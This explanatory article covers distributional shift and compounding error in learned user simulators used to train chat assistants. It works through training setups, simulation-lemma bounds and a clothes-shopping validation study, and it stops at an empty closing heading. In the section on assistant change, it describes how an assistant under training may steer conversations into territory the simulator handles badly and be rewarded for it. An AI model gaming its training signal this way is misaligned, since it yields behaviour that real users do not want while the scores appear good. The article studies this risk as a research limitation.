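# Distributional shift in learned user simulators during assistant training

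## What is a learned user simulator, and how is an assistant trained against one?

A user simulator is a model that writes the user's turns in a conversation with an assistant. Developers use one because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used in the final training of many assistants, requires tens of thousands of conversations, and people are slow, expensive, and quick to lose patience with a partly trained assistant. A learned user simulator ("learned simulator" for short) is a language model fine-tuned on what real people wrote in recorded conversations. So far, developers have more often used a role-playing simulator, which is a general assistant model prompted to act as a user, without fine-tuning on real users' messages.

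A learned simulator is trained on recordings of how people responded to one particular assistant, or a few. As the new assistant is trained, its behavior changes and so do its conversations, and the simulator has to produce user turns in conversations unlike any in its data. This is distributional shift, a difference between the histories in a model's training data and the histories it is given in use. A history is everything said in a conversation up to a given turn.

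### One step of training

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained small assistants against several simulators and described the training in enough detail to follow a single step from start to finish.

Before training, a language model summarised what the user wanted from each conversation in WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and OpenAI's models. Each summary serves as a goal, such as converting a website into a PDF. A training step draws 64 of these conversations and takes the goal from each, along with the person's real opening message when the learned simulator is used. The simulator receives the goal but the assistant doesn't, which is realistic because real users rarely give a full specification.

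The assistant replies to the opening message, the simulator writes the next user message, and the two alternate until the simulator signals the end of the conversation or they reach five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations. A conversation, or part of one, that the assistant and simulator generate together is called a rollout. Two judge models are given the user's goal and score the rollout for helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average score is the reward. If a task has a checkable answer, a program can replace the judges, for example by running unit tests on the assistant's code.

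The last step is to update the assistant's weights while keeping the simulator's frozen. Suh and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which generates a group of rollouts from the same starting point, five in this case, and compares their rewards with one another. It then adjusts the assistant's weights to make replies from the higher-scoring rollouts more probable and replies from the lower-scoring ones less probable.

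The comparison only works if the simulated users within a group are similar. When the team gave a role-playing simulator varying personas, one of them impatient, it had to keep the persona constant within each group. Otherwise, the update would have rewarded the assistant for being paired with an easy user. A full run took about 300 steps, or roughly 100,000 simulated conversations, in three days on eight GPUs. The same team's study with real people had 283 participants.

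### The user as transition dynamics

Reinforcement learning describes a learner that finds itself in a state, takes an action, and arrives in a new state with some reward. In a conversation the history serves as the state and the assistant's reply is the action. The assistant policy, written $\pi$, is the assistant seen as a rule that gives a probability to each reply, given the conversation so far. What moves the conversation to its next state is the user writing back. So the user fills the place that physics fills for a robot, and the transition dynamics are the probabilities of the user's next message, given the history and the assistant's last reply. With $u$ for user messages, $a$ for assistant replies and $h_t = (u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_t)$ for the history up to the user's $t$-th message:

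$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad u_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, u_{t+1}).$$

Real people supply $P$. A simulator supplies an approximation, $\hat P$. (There is a wrinkle: the user's next message also depends on the goal, which the assistant can't observe and has to infer from the history. Strictly speaking the assistant is acting under partial observability.)

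Training can go wrong through errors in $\hat P$ or in the reward. A judge biased towards long answers gives a high score to a padded reply that a person would find tiresome, so the reward is wrong even if the conversation is perfectly lifelike. A simulator that supplies whatever information the assistant asks for, however often it asks, generates a transcript that no person would have produced, though the judge may score it correctly. Using different judges, as Suh and colleagues did for one of their evaluations, can expose a biased reward. It does much less about unrealistic dynamics, because a new judge would still be scoring the same unrealistic conversations.

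### Two decades of simulated callers

In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert formally described dialogue systems as Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. Spoken dialogue systems of that era did jobs like booking flights, and researchers wanted them to learn when to ask, when to confirm and when to stop.

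Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explained in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* that the available recordings of dialogues were far too few to explore the possible states and strategies, and that the best strategy might not occur in a set of recordings of any size. Researchers therefore fitted a statistical user model to the recorded dialogues, then let the system learn by trial and error against that model. The system could then depart from the recorded strategies and find better ones. But a model fitted to recordings has the least data to draw on when the strategy is new, and the survey already notes in its footnotes the difficulty of building a user model that "generalises well to unseen dialogue situations".

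Early user simulators were very small models. Eckert's 1997 bigram model used counts to estimate how often each type of user response followed each type of system action. It ignored everything earlier in the call, so a simulated traveller could lose track of his destination. Levin's version kept only sensible pairings of action and response. Scheffler and Young gave the simulated user an explicit goal and rules for sticking to it, and Pietquin combined their approach with Levin's. Later simulators included agenda-based ones, which keep a stack of things the user still intends to say, and neural ones, which learn the next user action from data. Gao, Galley and Li (2018) review both kinds in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* and call the gap between simulators and humans the major limitation of user simulation.

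In an early experiment, reported in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues fitted three user models to the same corpus of 697 travel-booking dialogues and trained a flight-booking strategy against each. The strategy trained against the bigram model scored 129.9 points when tested on that same model, well ahead of the best handcrafted system at 108.2, but only 62.9 when tested on Pietquin's more elaborate model. Strategies trained against the better user models did fine when tested on the bigram model. The experiment didn't measure performance with real callers, but it shows that a high score against the training simulator doesn't prove a strategy is good.

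### Fitting a simulator to logs

Current learned simulators follow the same first phase but use free text instead of a short list of action types. Probably the clearest example is UserLM-8b, an eight-billion-parameter model that Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and removed near-duplicates, which left 384,336. A single prompt template had accounted for as many as 81,196 conversations. They used 343,951 of the remaining conversations for training, and no user appears in both the training and test data.

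Ordinary assistant training would teach a model to predict the assistant's words in these logs. UserLM-8b learns the other side. For each conversation GPT-4o wrote a short summary of the user's goal, with the whole conversation as its input, which brings in a bias of its own. The level of detail in that summary took some tuning. Without any goal there is no way to steer the simulator towards a task, and with a complete specification it just copies the specification out. A conversation of $K$ turns then becomes $K+1$ training examples, one for each user message and one for the end-of-conversation signal. With $z$ for the goal, fitting minimises

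$$-\sum_{t=0}^{K} \log \hat P_\theta(u_{t+1} \mid z, h_t, a_t),$$

where the first message has only the goal to condition on, and $u_{K+1}$ is the end signal. The assistant's replies appear only to the right of the bar. They are context, and the loss covers the user's words alone. The learned simulator in Suh and colleagues' experiments uses the same loss, counting the marker that closes a user's turn as one of the user's words. Fitting therefore carries plenty of information about what people write after the sort of reply ChatGPT gave them, and nothing direct about any other sort.

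UserLM-8b matches real users well by the usual measure, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, its perplexity on the human messages was 7.42, compared with 36.29 for the instruction-tuned Llama model of the same size given a role-playing prompt. Naous and colleagues also found that starting from a base model, which has had no assistant training, worked better than starting from a finished assistant. They guess that the text used to train assistants is further from how users write.

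A role-playing simulator needs no training on conversation logs. Its maker writes a prompt along the lines of "you are a human user, don't put in much effort, make the odd mistake", and it can be used in any domain, which explains its popularity. But its errors come largely from its training as an assistant. In one test, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, avoided giving one in only 39% of trials, compared with 94% for the learned simulator UserLM-8b. The prompted models also hardly ever ended a conversation. In Suh and colleagues' study, assistants trained against learned simulators did better with real people, which is a reason to prefer them, although a learned simulator's errors depend on whose replies were in the logs.

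An assistant's measured performance can depend heavily on the choice of simulator. Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 maths and Python tasks, with ten conversations per task. It succeeded in 74.6% of conversations when another GPT-4o played the user and in 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower figure more realistic, and it may be, but no human users attempted those tasks, so neither figure can be checked against human results.

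The experiment can't show how much of the 17-point drop reflects realistic vagueness and how much is an artefact of using a small, filtered model. Roughly 12 of the 17 points come from maths, where success fell from 85% to 46%; on coding it fell from 70% to 63%. The maths problems couldn't be solved without every piece of information, and UserLM-8b revealed only 76.5% of the pieces on average, compared with 97.1% for the prompted GPT-4o. Real people leave things out too, but how often they do so on these tasks is unknown. The team also filtered UserLM-8b's output, discarding verbatim repetitions and any message over 25 words, because long messages tended to give away the whole problem, and blocked its end signal. Without these measures, the output was not good enough to use.

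### When the assistant changes

Call the assistant in the logs the data-collecting assistant, and write it $\beta$. When an assistant $\pi$ talks to real people, a given history has probability

$$p_\pi(h_t) = p(u_1)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\, P(u_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k).$$

Changing the assistant from $\beta$ to $\pi$ leaves the people, $P$, unchanged, so the probability of a history is multiplied by the product of the ratios $\pi(a_k \mid h_k)/\beta(a_k \mid h_k)$. Distributional shift is the difference between $p_\beta$, which supplied the simulator's training histories, and the distribution of histories the simulator receives while $\pi$ is being trained. Coverage is the extent to which the recorded conversations include the histories that $\pi$ produces. Suh and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own simulator, whose logs contain only conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and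 GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. As the assistant changes, it may steer conversations toward histories missing from the logs, elicit unrealistic messages from the simulator, and be rewarded for doing so. They raise this as a limitation and did not measure it.

Suppose a user asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Suppose also that the assistants in the logs nearly always wrote the letter at once, and that users then asked for a shorter or firmer version, or simply left. The new assistant has learned to ask three questions first, one per turn: how long the boiler has been out, whether the tenant has already complained, and whether the aim is a repair or a rent reduction. If the assistant in the logs had a 1 in 20 chance of asking a question instead of answering, independently at each turn, one conversation in 8,000 would start with three questions in a row. In a training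 set the size of UserLM-8b's, that makes about 43 conversations, even if all of them ran long enough. Those 43 would be spread over every subject people bring to a chatbot, and perhaps none would involve a letter.

The simulator still has to write something after each question. Some real tenants would answer properly, some would type "just write it", and a few would close the window. The simulator might instead invent tidy answers to all three questions. The assistant would then produce a better letter without any penalty for asking, and training would make it ask questions more often than people would tolerate. Or the simulator might request a firmer tone in a letter that doesn't exist yet, or end the conversation, and the assistant would unlearn a habit that many tenants would have welcomed.

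## Why do a simulator's errors grow over a conversation?

A simulator can end up with an unfamiliar history in two ways. The assistant may have written something that the assistants in the logs seldom wrote, like the three questions about the boiler. Or the simulator may have written something a turn or two earlier that no tenant would have written. That message stays in the history, and later messages build on it.

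Fitting does not train the simulator to recover from its own mistakes. When UserLM-8b learned to predict a person's fourth message, the first three in its input also came from a real person. In a rollout, the simulator's own messages take their place, a mismatch that machine-learning researchers call exposure bias. Suppose the simulated tenant answers the first question with a neat paragraph of dates, temperatures and the names of two plumbers. Few people in the logs write like that, so the simulator has few examples of what such a person would write next. It will probably write another neat paragraph, and by the third question the assistant is talking to a user unlike almost anyone in the logs. This growth of error over turns, as a model's outputs become part of its later inputs, is called compounding error.

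*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on how much a simulator's errors can distort an assistant's score. The proof is short and uses nothing specific to language.

### The bound, line by line

Take one assistant policy $\pi$ and let it hold conversations of $H$ turns, first with real people and then with the simulator. As before, $p_\pi(h_t)$ is the probability of a history when people supply the user's turns. Write $\hat p_\pi(h_t)$ for its probability when the simulator does. The gap between the two at turn $t$ is

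$$\Delta_t = \sum_{h_t} \left| p_\pi(h_t) - \hat p_\pi(h_t) \right|,$$

which is 0 if the conversations are statistically identical and 2 if they have no history in common. The one-step error at a single history is the same kind of distance, taken over the user's next message:

$$e(h,a) = \sum_{u} \left| P(u \mid h,a) - \hat P(u \mid h,a) \right|.$$

Let $\delta_t$ be the average of $e(h_t,a_t)$ over the histories and replies that $\pi$ produces at turn $t$ with real people. A $\delta_t$ of 0.05 means that the simulator puts, on average, 2.5% of its probability on the wrong messages, because $e$ counts misplaced probability twice, once for the messages that get too little and once for those that get too much.

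Both sets of conversations open the same way, so $\Delta_1 = 0$. (That is fair if the simulator receives a person's real opening message, as the learned one did in Suh and colleagues' training.) Each turn multiplies a history's probability by $\pi P$ with real people and by $\pi \hat P$ with the simulator. Subtract the simulated version from the real one, and add and subtract $p_\pi(h_t)\,\pi\,\hat P$ in the middle:

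$$p_\pi(h_t)\,\pi P - \hat p_\pi(h_t)\,\pi \hat P \;=\; p_\pi(h_t)\,\pi\,(P - \hat P) \;+\; \big(p_\pi(h_t) - \hat p_\pi(h_t)\big)\,\pi \hat P.$$

Now take absolute values and sum over every possible history. The first term on the right becomes $\delta_t$, the fresh error of this turn. In the second, $\pi$ and $\hat P$ are probabilities that sum to one, which leaves $\Delta_t$, the gap from earlier turns. So

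$$\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \delta_t, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Delta_{t+1} \le \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \cdots + \delta_t.$$

The gap between histories grows by at most one helping of one-step error per turn.

Rewards come in last. Suppose the assistant earns a reward after each of the user's answers, never larger than $R_{\max}$ in size. The expected reward at turn $t$ can then differ between the two settings by at most $R_{\max}\Delta_{t+1}$. The return, $J$, is the sum of all the rewards, and adding up over the conversation gives

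$$\left|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right| \;\le\; R_{\max}\sum_{i=1}^{H} (H-i+1)\,\delta_i .$$

This is Theorem 3.2 of Wang and colleagues, who number the turns from zero, so their weight for turn $i$ is $H-i$. An error in the first turn can spoil all $H$ rewards, while an error in the last turn can spoil only one.

The simulator's own mistakes enter the bound through the carried-over term. Only histories that real people would have produced count towards $\delta_t$. Once a simulated conversation reaches a history that no real one would, the bound counts it as entirely wrong, however well the simulator does afterwards.

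### How much of the growth comes from the reward scheme

With $\delta = 0.05$ at every turn, the bound has the following values, in units of $R_{\max}$. The largest arithmetically possible difference is in brackets.

| Turns | A reward at every turn | One reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 (10) | 0.25 (2) |
| 20 | 10.5 (40) | 1.0 (2) |
| 100 | 252.5 (200) | 5.0 (2) |

Going from 5 turns to 20 multiplies the first column by 14 and the second by 4. With a single reward at the end, only the final gap between histories matters, which is at most $H\delta$. In Wang and colleagues' proof, the gap between histories grows linearly, although their abstract describes the shift as compounding "quadratically over turns". The quadratic growth comes only from summing the growing gap over a growing number of rewards.

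Their own training gives one reward, for the finished document or the final answer, after at most seven rounds, so the relevant limit for their experiments is $7\delta$ instead of $28\delta$. The same reasoning applies to Suh and colleagues, whose judges score the conversation as a whole. On a scale from 0 to 10, an error of 0.05 in each of five turns could change the expected score by at most 1.25 points.

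The 0.05 is illustrative, and a real value would be hard to measure. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a recording contains one outcome, not the distribution it came from. In chat logs, nearly every history occurs only once, with one person's answer. Fitting can instead lower the log loss, and with it the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\kappa$, which measures how much worse the simulator predicts people's messages than the true probabilities would. Since $\delta \le \sqrt{2\kappa}$, guaranteeing $\delta \le 0.05$ this way requires $\kappa$ to be at most 0.00125 nats for a whole message, or about 0.00006 per token for a 20-token message. UserLM-8b's perplexity of 7.42 amounts to about 2 nats per token, but it is unknown how much of that is the model's error and how much is people being hard to predict.

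If $\delta$ is measured on exact wording, it may well be closer to 2 than to 0.05 for current simulators. Much of that difference would be harmless. For example, "shorter pls" and "can you shorten it" lead the assistant to do the same thing. The theorem gives useful figures only after someone groups messages that are equivalent for the assistant and the judge, and deciding which messages are equivalent is a judgement call.

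### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh proved the original version of this argument, the simulation lemma, in 2002. They considered an agent that explores an unknown environment with $N$ states and uses a model of it to evaluate plans of $T$ steps. They showed that the model's estimate of any policy's $T$-step return is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value if every transition probability and expected reward in the model is within $\alpha$ of the truth, where $\alpha$ is of the order of $(\varepsilon/(NTG))^2$ and $G$ is the largest possible $T$-step return.

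Accuracy in every state is hard to achieve, but their algorithm could achieve it because it counted its visits. It treated a state as known only after trying each action there often enough, and its model sent every transition out of the known states to a single dead-end state. A language model has no such state, so it still writes a fluent message when given a history unlike anything in the logs.

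In the modern form, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) give in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the transitions shifts the return by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ corresponds to the number of turns. This factor is squared, as the number of turns is in the conversational bound with a reward at every turn. According to the survey, some researchers keep rollouts in a learned model to fewer than ten steps because of this squared factor.

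For long horizons the additive version overstates the damage. The last row of the table, with a limit of 5.0 on a quantity that can't exceed 2, is a case of it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the trouble to charging the same error at every step, as if probability that has already gone astray could go astray again. They track the overlap between the two distributions instead. If the one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every state, each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon/2$ of the overlap, so at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ that is 60% after 20 turns, a gap of 0.79 where addition gives 1.0. After 100 turns the gap is 1.84, close to the maximum but no longer past it. (Their condition is stricter than Wang and colleagues', which only concerns the average. If only the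 average is small, the errors may all fall on conversations that haven't diverged yet, and then addition is right.)

Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to show that no better bound is possible under their condition. In a conversational version of it, the assistant earns one point for each turn after which the user is still there. Real users never leave, while simulated ones have a 2.5% chance per turn of leaving for good. Over 20 turns, the simulated score is on average 4.5 points below the real score of 20. If instead real users leave at that rate and simulated ones stay, the simulated score is 4.5 points too high. This second case is plausible, because the prompted simulators in Naous and colleagues' tests hardly ever ended a conversation.

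There is also a more optimistic line of theory. Fitting a simulator is a form of imitation learning, with the user as the expert to imitate, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a guarantee for imitation in which the length of the task drops out. With $n$ recorded trajectories, $|\Pi|$ candidate models and a permitted failure probability $\eta$, fitting by log loss gives

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\eta)}{n},$$

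where $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, here taken over whole trajectories. There is no $H$ on the right-hand side. The paper's main horizon-free analysis is for experts who always do the same thing in the same situation, which users certainly don't. But part of the advantage carries over to unpredictable users, because the divergences of the separate turns add up exactly to that of the whole conversation. The gap between histories after $H$ turns is therefore at most $\sqrt{2H\kappa}$. With the $\kappa$ of 0.00125 from above, that is 0.22 after 20 turns, compared with 1.0 from adding up one-step errors.

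So a simulator with a very low log loss could stay close to real users for a long time, but only if its loss is that low on the conversations it will have.

### Low error on whose conversations?

In Wang and colleagues' theorem, $\delta_t$ is an average over the histories that the new assistant $\pi$ produces with real people. Fine-tuning directly optimizes only the average over histories recorded with the data-collecting assistant $\beta$, and the two averages can differ greatly.

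The coverage ratio limits how far. For a policy $\pi$ and a data distribution $\nu$, Ross and Bagnell define it as the largest value of

$$\frac{D_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}$$

over all states and actions, where $D_\pi(s,a)$ is how often $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. For a conversation this fraction is the familiar product of ratios between the two assistants:

$$C_t = \max_{h_t,\,a_t}\; \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid h_k)}{\beta(a_k \mid h_k)}, \qquad \delta_t(\pi) \le C_t\,\delta_t(\beta).$$

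Suppose the assistants in the logs answered with a question 20% of the time, and the new one does so 80% of the time. For simplicity, assume that they all ask the same questions and that each choice to ask one is independent of earlier turns. The new assistant is then 4 times as likely to ask a question at any one turn, and $4^5 = 1{,}024$ times as likely to ask five in a row. Among conversations that last five turns, the assistant asks a question at every turn in 0.032% of the logged ones and 33% of the new assistant's.

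Suppose also that the simulator is perfect except after those five questions, where it always writes a message that no person would write. Its average one-step error at that turn is then 0.00064 on the logs and 0.66 with the new assistant. An evaluation on held-out logs would miss almost all of this error, because those logs also come from the old assistants.

Wang and colleagues' other result, Theorem 3.1, gives a second way to measure the move, by comparing two assistants talking to the same real users. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the distance between their reply distributions at turn $t$, averaged over one assistant's histories, then their histories differ by at most $\varepsilon_1 + \cdots + \varepsilon_{t-1}$ at turn $t$. Their returns differ by at most $R_{\max}\sum_i (H-i+1)\varepsilon_i$, in the numbering used above. Theorem 3.2 uses the same algebra for a fixed assistant and a changing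 user. In the example $\varepsilon_t$ is 1.2, so within two turns the bound on the gap between histories exceeds 2, the largest possible gap. The exact gap is smaller but still large, with the two assistants' conversations overlapping by 12% after five turns.

Wang and colleagues read Theorem 3.1 as proof that errors compound quadratically in a rival method, in which the assistant practises single replies to recorded histories and never has a conversation. This overstates the theorem, which limits the difference between two returns in either direction, so a large difference could be the improvement that training was meant to bring. An upper limit also can't show that any harm occurs. Showing harm requires an example that reaches the limit, of the kind Lobel and Parr constructed.

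Ross and Bagnell analyse a procedure in which someone collects data once, fits a model and finds the best policy in that model, as is usual with a learned simulator. They bound how much worse the resulting policy can be than any rival policy. The bound is the model's error on the training data, multiplied by a factor for the horizon and by the average of two coverage ratios, plus any shortfall in the optimisation. One ratio belongs to the rival policy and is unavoidable, because nobody can learn to match a policy that spends its time where there is no data. The other belongs to the newly trained policy, and Ross and Bagnell call its presence the major drawback of the procedure. If the new policy reaches situations that the old one never reached, this ratio is infinite, and the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the old.

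They also ran the procedure on a simulated helicopter learning to hover, with three ways of collecting the data: small random variations around the target position, flights by an expert controller, and expert flights with added noise. In each of two versions of the task, only one of the three gave a good controller. Repeatedly collecting new data with the current controller worked with all three.

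The second of the survey's two simulation lemmas builds the distinction into the bound. The version in Luo and colleagues measures the model's error on the logged distribution, where fitting can reduce it, and then adds a penalty for the distance between the new policy and the data-collecting one:

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_m} \;+\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}.$$

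Here $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's average divergence from reality on the logs, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest divergence between the two policies at any state. More logs from the same assistants can shrink the first term but not the second. The formula is useless for numerical estimates, though. In the example with the questions, $\varepsilon_\pi$ is 0.83. With an effective horizon of five turns, the second term is 64 $R_{\max}$, even though the total reward can't exceed 5 $R_{\max}$. The term would drop below 5 $R_{\max}$ only for an assistant that had hardly changed, with $\varepsilon_\pi$ under 0.005.

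The coverage ratio is pessimistic too. It allows for a simulator whose errors all fall in the worst possible place, but a language model fitted to hundreds of thousands of conversations has surely learned something general about how people respond to questions. It may do tolerably well on the fifth question in a row even if it has seen few conversations with that many. The ratio also multiplies from turn to turn only because the state includes the whole conversation. If people's answers depended mainly on the last two replies, the relevant figure in the example would be 16. How well simulators generalise in this way has to be measured, because a bound can't determine it.

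### What happens short of the worst case

A history records the whole conversation, so once two conversations diverge, their histories never match again, and $\Delta_t$ can only stay level or rise. But the parts that affect the reward can still match again later. Suppose the simulated tenant says that the boiler has been out for three weeks, when the real one would have said two. If the user reads the draft a turn later and corrects the mistake, the finished letter earns the same score it would have earned without it. Real users make such corrections, and a simulator that receives the user's goal at every turn may make them too. Errors can also cancel in the score. For example, a simulator that is too willing to answer questions and too fussy about drafts could still produce the right average score.

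The best measurements of how error builds up come from robotics. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained small neural networks to predict a system's next state from its current state and an action. They then fed the predictions back in as inputs and compared the results with what the system actually did. Their main test system had three variables and an adjustable stability parameter $\rho$. Disturbances die away when $\rho$ is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

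Stability affected prediction error more than any other factor tested. In clearly stable systems, the error soon settled at a constant level rather than multiplying from step to step. As $\rho$ approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and beyond 1 the predictions diverged too fast to plot. More noise made the predictions worse overall but didn't make them diverge any faster. Raising the number of variables from 3 to 81, while keeping the dynamics comparable, had much the same effect. Larger networks hardly helped on this simple system, and more data hardly helped beyond about ten training trajectories. In tests on simulated robots, the ranking of model types changed from one robot to the next.

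If conversation behaves similarly, the task may affect error growth more than the simulator's size does. A request to shorten a paragraph looks stable, since the user can compare each draft with what they want and ask for corrections. A long coding session looks much less stable, because an early misunderstanding can shape everything after it. This is only an analogy, since Lambert and colleagues measured squared error in positions and angles, and conversation has no $\rho$ to look up. The levelling-off is also not very reassuring, because in most of their systems it came after the predictions had become useless for control.

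One of their side experiments is closer to assistant training. In the main tests, the model received the actions that had actually been taken, regardless of the states it predicted. In the side experiment, the controller chose each action based on the predicted state, as an assistant in a rollout replies to what the simulator has written. The error rose about tenfold in all three simulated robots. The controllers came from the same random family as those that had generated the training data, so the error rose even without new kinds of behavior. Lambert and colleagues left the effect of a policy that changes during training to future work.

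## How do simulators behave with assistants they were not trained on?

The most direct test is to record people talking to two different assistants, fit a simulator to the conversations with one, and then have it talk to the other. If the simulator's behavior changes as people's did, it has learned something about users that carries over. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) ran this test on online clothes shopping in *ConvApparel* and called it counterfactual validation. Both assistants stay fixed throughout, so any error comes from the simulator's unfamiliarity with an assistant rather than from an assistant that has learned to exploit it.

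### A helpful shop assistant and an unhelpful one

The Google team paid 897 people to look for shoes, outerwear and other clothes by chatting with a recommender, which answered each message with some text and a row of up to 12 products. Four in five tasks went to a "good" agent, which had instructions to be helpful and a solid product search. The rest went to a "bad" agent, which had instructions to misread keywords slightly, focus on the least important criterion, add fun facts, and repeat questions the shopper had already answered. Its search also used incomplete product information. In one transcript, it responded to a request for black heels without straps by mentioning that the tallest heels ever recorded were over a foot high.

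The shoppers didn't know that there were two agents. After each conversation, they reviewed it turn by turn and ticked boxes for how they had felt. They reported more frustration with the bad agent than with the other (0.16 vs. 0.06), more confusion (0.10 vs. 0.06), and less satisfaction (0.23 vs. 0.38). They also accepted fewer recommendations from the bad agent, but that difference was not statistically significant.

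Meshi and colleagues then built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. The first was an ordinary role-playing simulator. In its prompt, they wrote that a shopper who makes no progress will probably feel worse over time, and that the shopper can leave at any time. The second was also prompted, but it received the three most similar human conversations as examples at each turn. The third was a learned simulator, fine-tuned on the shoppers' messages. For the counterfactual test, the researchers took the second simulator's examples and the third's training data only from conversations with the good agent, then tested both simulators with the bad one.

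The table shows how far each simulator's behavior is from that of the people who talked to the bad agent, measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The statistic is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A value of 0.44 for the number of turns means that, at some cut-off length, the share of conversations that had ended differs by 44 percentage points between the simulator and the people. The first column compares two groups of real shoppers, both with the good agent, to show how much distance to expect from chance alone.

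| Per conversation | People vs people | Role-playing | With examples, good agent only | Learned, good agent only | Learned, both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Words written | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Turns with a question | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Preferences stated | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Critiques of a product | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
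| Recommendations accepted | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Recommendations rejected | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Of the three simulators that had no bad-agent data, the learned one came closest to real shoppers on eight of the study's eleven measures, counting three that the table leaves out. (The paper's appendix says that the simulator with examples beat the learned one on eight of eleven, but the figures printed there show the reverse.)

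The last two columns bear most directly on distributional shift. One learned simulator was fitted without any bad-agent conversations, and the other was fitted with them. The first was closer to people on eight measures, tied on two, and further away only on greetings and thanks, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the bad agent did little harm. The reverse test, from the bad agent to the good one, had similar results. There were too few bad-agent conversations for fine-tuning, so Meshi and colleagues ran this test only on the simulator that was given examples. When tested with the good agent, the version given only bad-agent examples was closer to people than the version given both kinds on six measures, tied on one, and further away on four.

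In this experiment, the simulators did not do clearly worse with an assistant they had not been trained on. This is probably the most encouraging result in the literature for learned simulators, but there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Meshi and colleagues report only one fine-tuned model per condition, so some of the difference between the last two columns may be due to chance. The simulators' ordinary errors are also large enough to hide a modest effect of shift. Even with both agents in its training data, the learned simulator differed from people by 0.62 on conversation length when it talked to the good agent.

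The bad agent may not have been very different from what the simulator was trained on either. Some shoppers got frustrated with the good agent too, so the fine-tuning data included annoyed customers, and the underlying Gemini model was presumably trained on many complaints about poor service. Most of the human conversations also ended within three turns, which leaves little time for errors to compound. Meshi and colleagues point out that they tried only one kind of bad agent, and not, for instance, a wordy, repetitive or unusually formal one. An experiment by Guy Tennenholtz and colleagues covers more agents. A new assistant that people like better, which is what training is supposed to produce, would be a different test.

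The measures count behaviors per conversation, so a simulator that complained at the right overall rate but at random moments would score well. This is a weakness because training an assistant requires complaints to follow the replies that warrant them.

### What counts as frustration

The simulators can't fill in a survey about their feelings, so another language model rated the transcripts for satisfaction, frustration and confusion. By its ratings, the learned simulator and the one given examples both became more frustrated with the bad agent, as real shoppers had. In a summary for Google's research blog, Meshi and Goldman (2026) say the role-playing simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient, even though its prompt described how a shopper's mood could worsen.

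The judge's ratings correlated only weakly with what individual shoppers reported, with a rank correlation of 0.17 for both satisfaction and frustration (1 would be perfect agreement in ordering). Human raters who read the same kind of transcript did no better, at 0.16 for satisfaction and 0.12 for frustration, but they agreed fairly well with the judge, at 0.58 and 0.49. Apparently a lot of irritation doesn't show in the text. A simulator that writes only text can at best reproduce the irritation that does show, and an assistant trained against it gets no signal from a shopper who is fed up but says "ok thanks".

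Meshi and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish human conversations from simulated ones. It was 99% accurate on conversations it hadn't seen, and gave the simulators' conversations an average human-likeness score of 0.004 out of 1. A much simpler classifier that used only single words and pairs of words was 92% accurate, so much of the difference is in vocabulary, which may not matter for training. The learned simulator's conversations differed from human ones in subtler ways, however. A classifier trained to detect only the role-playing simulator labeled nearly all of the learned simulator's conversations as human, with an average score of 0.963, but one trained on the learned simulator still detected the role-playing one.

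### Replacing the simulated customer with real people

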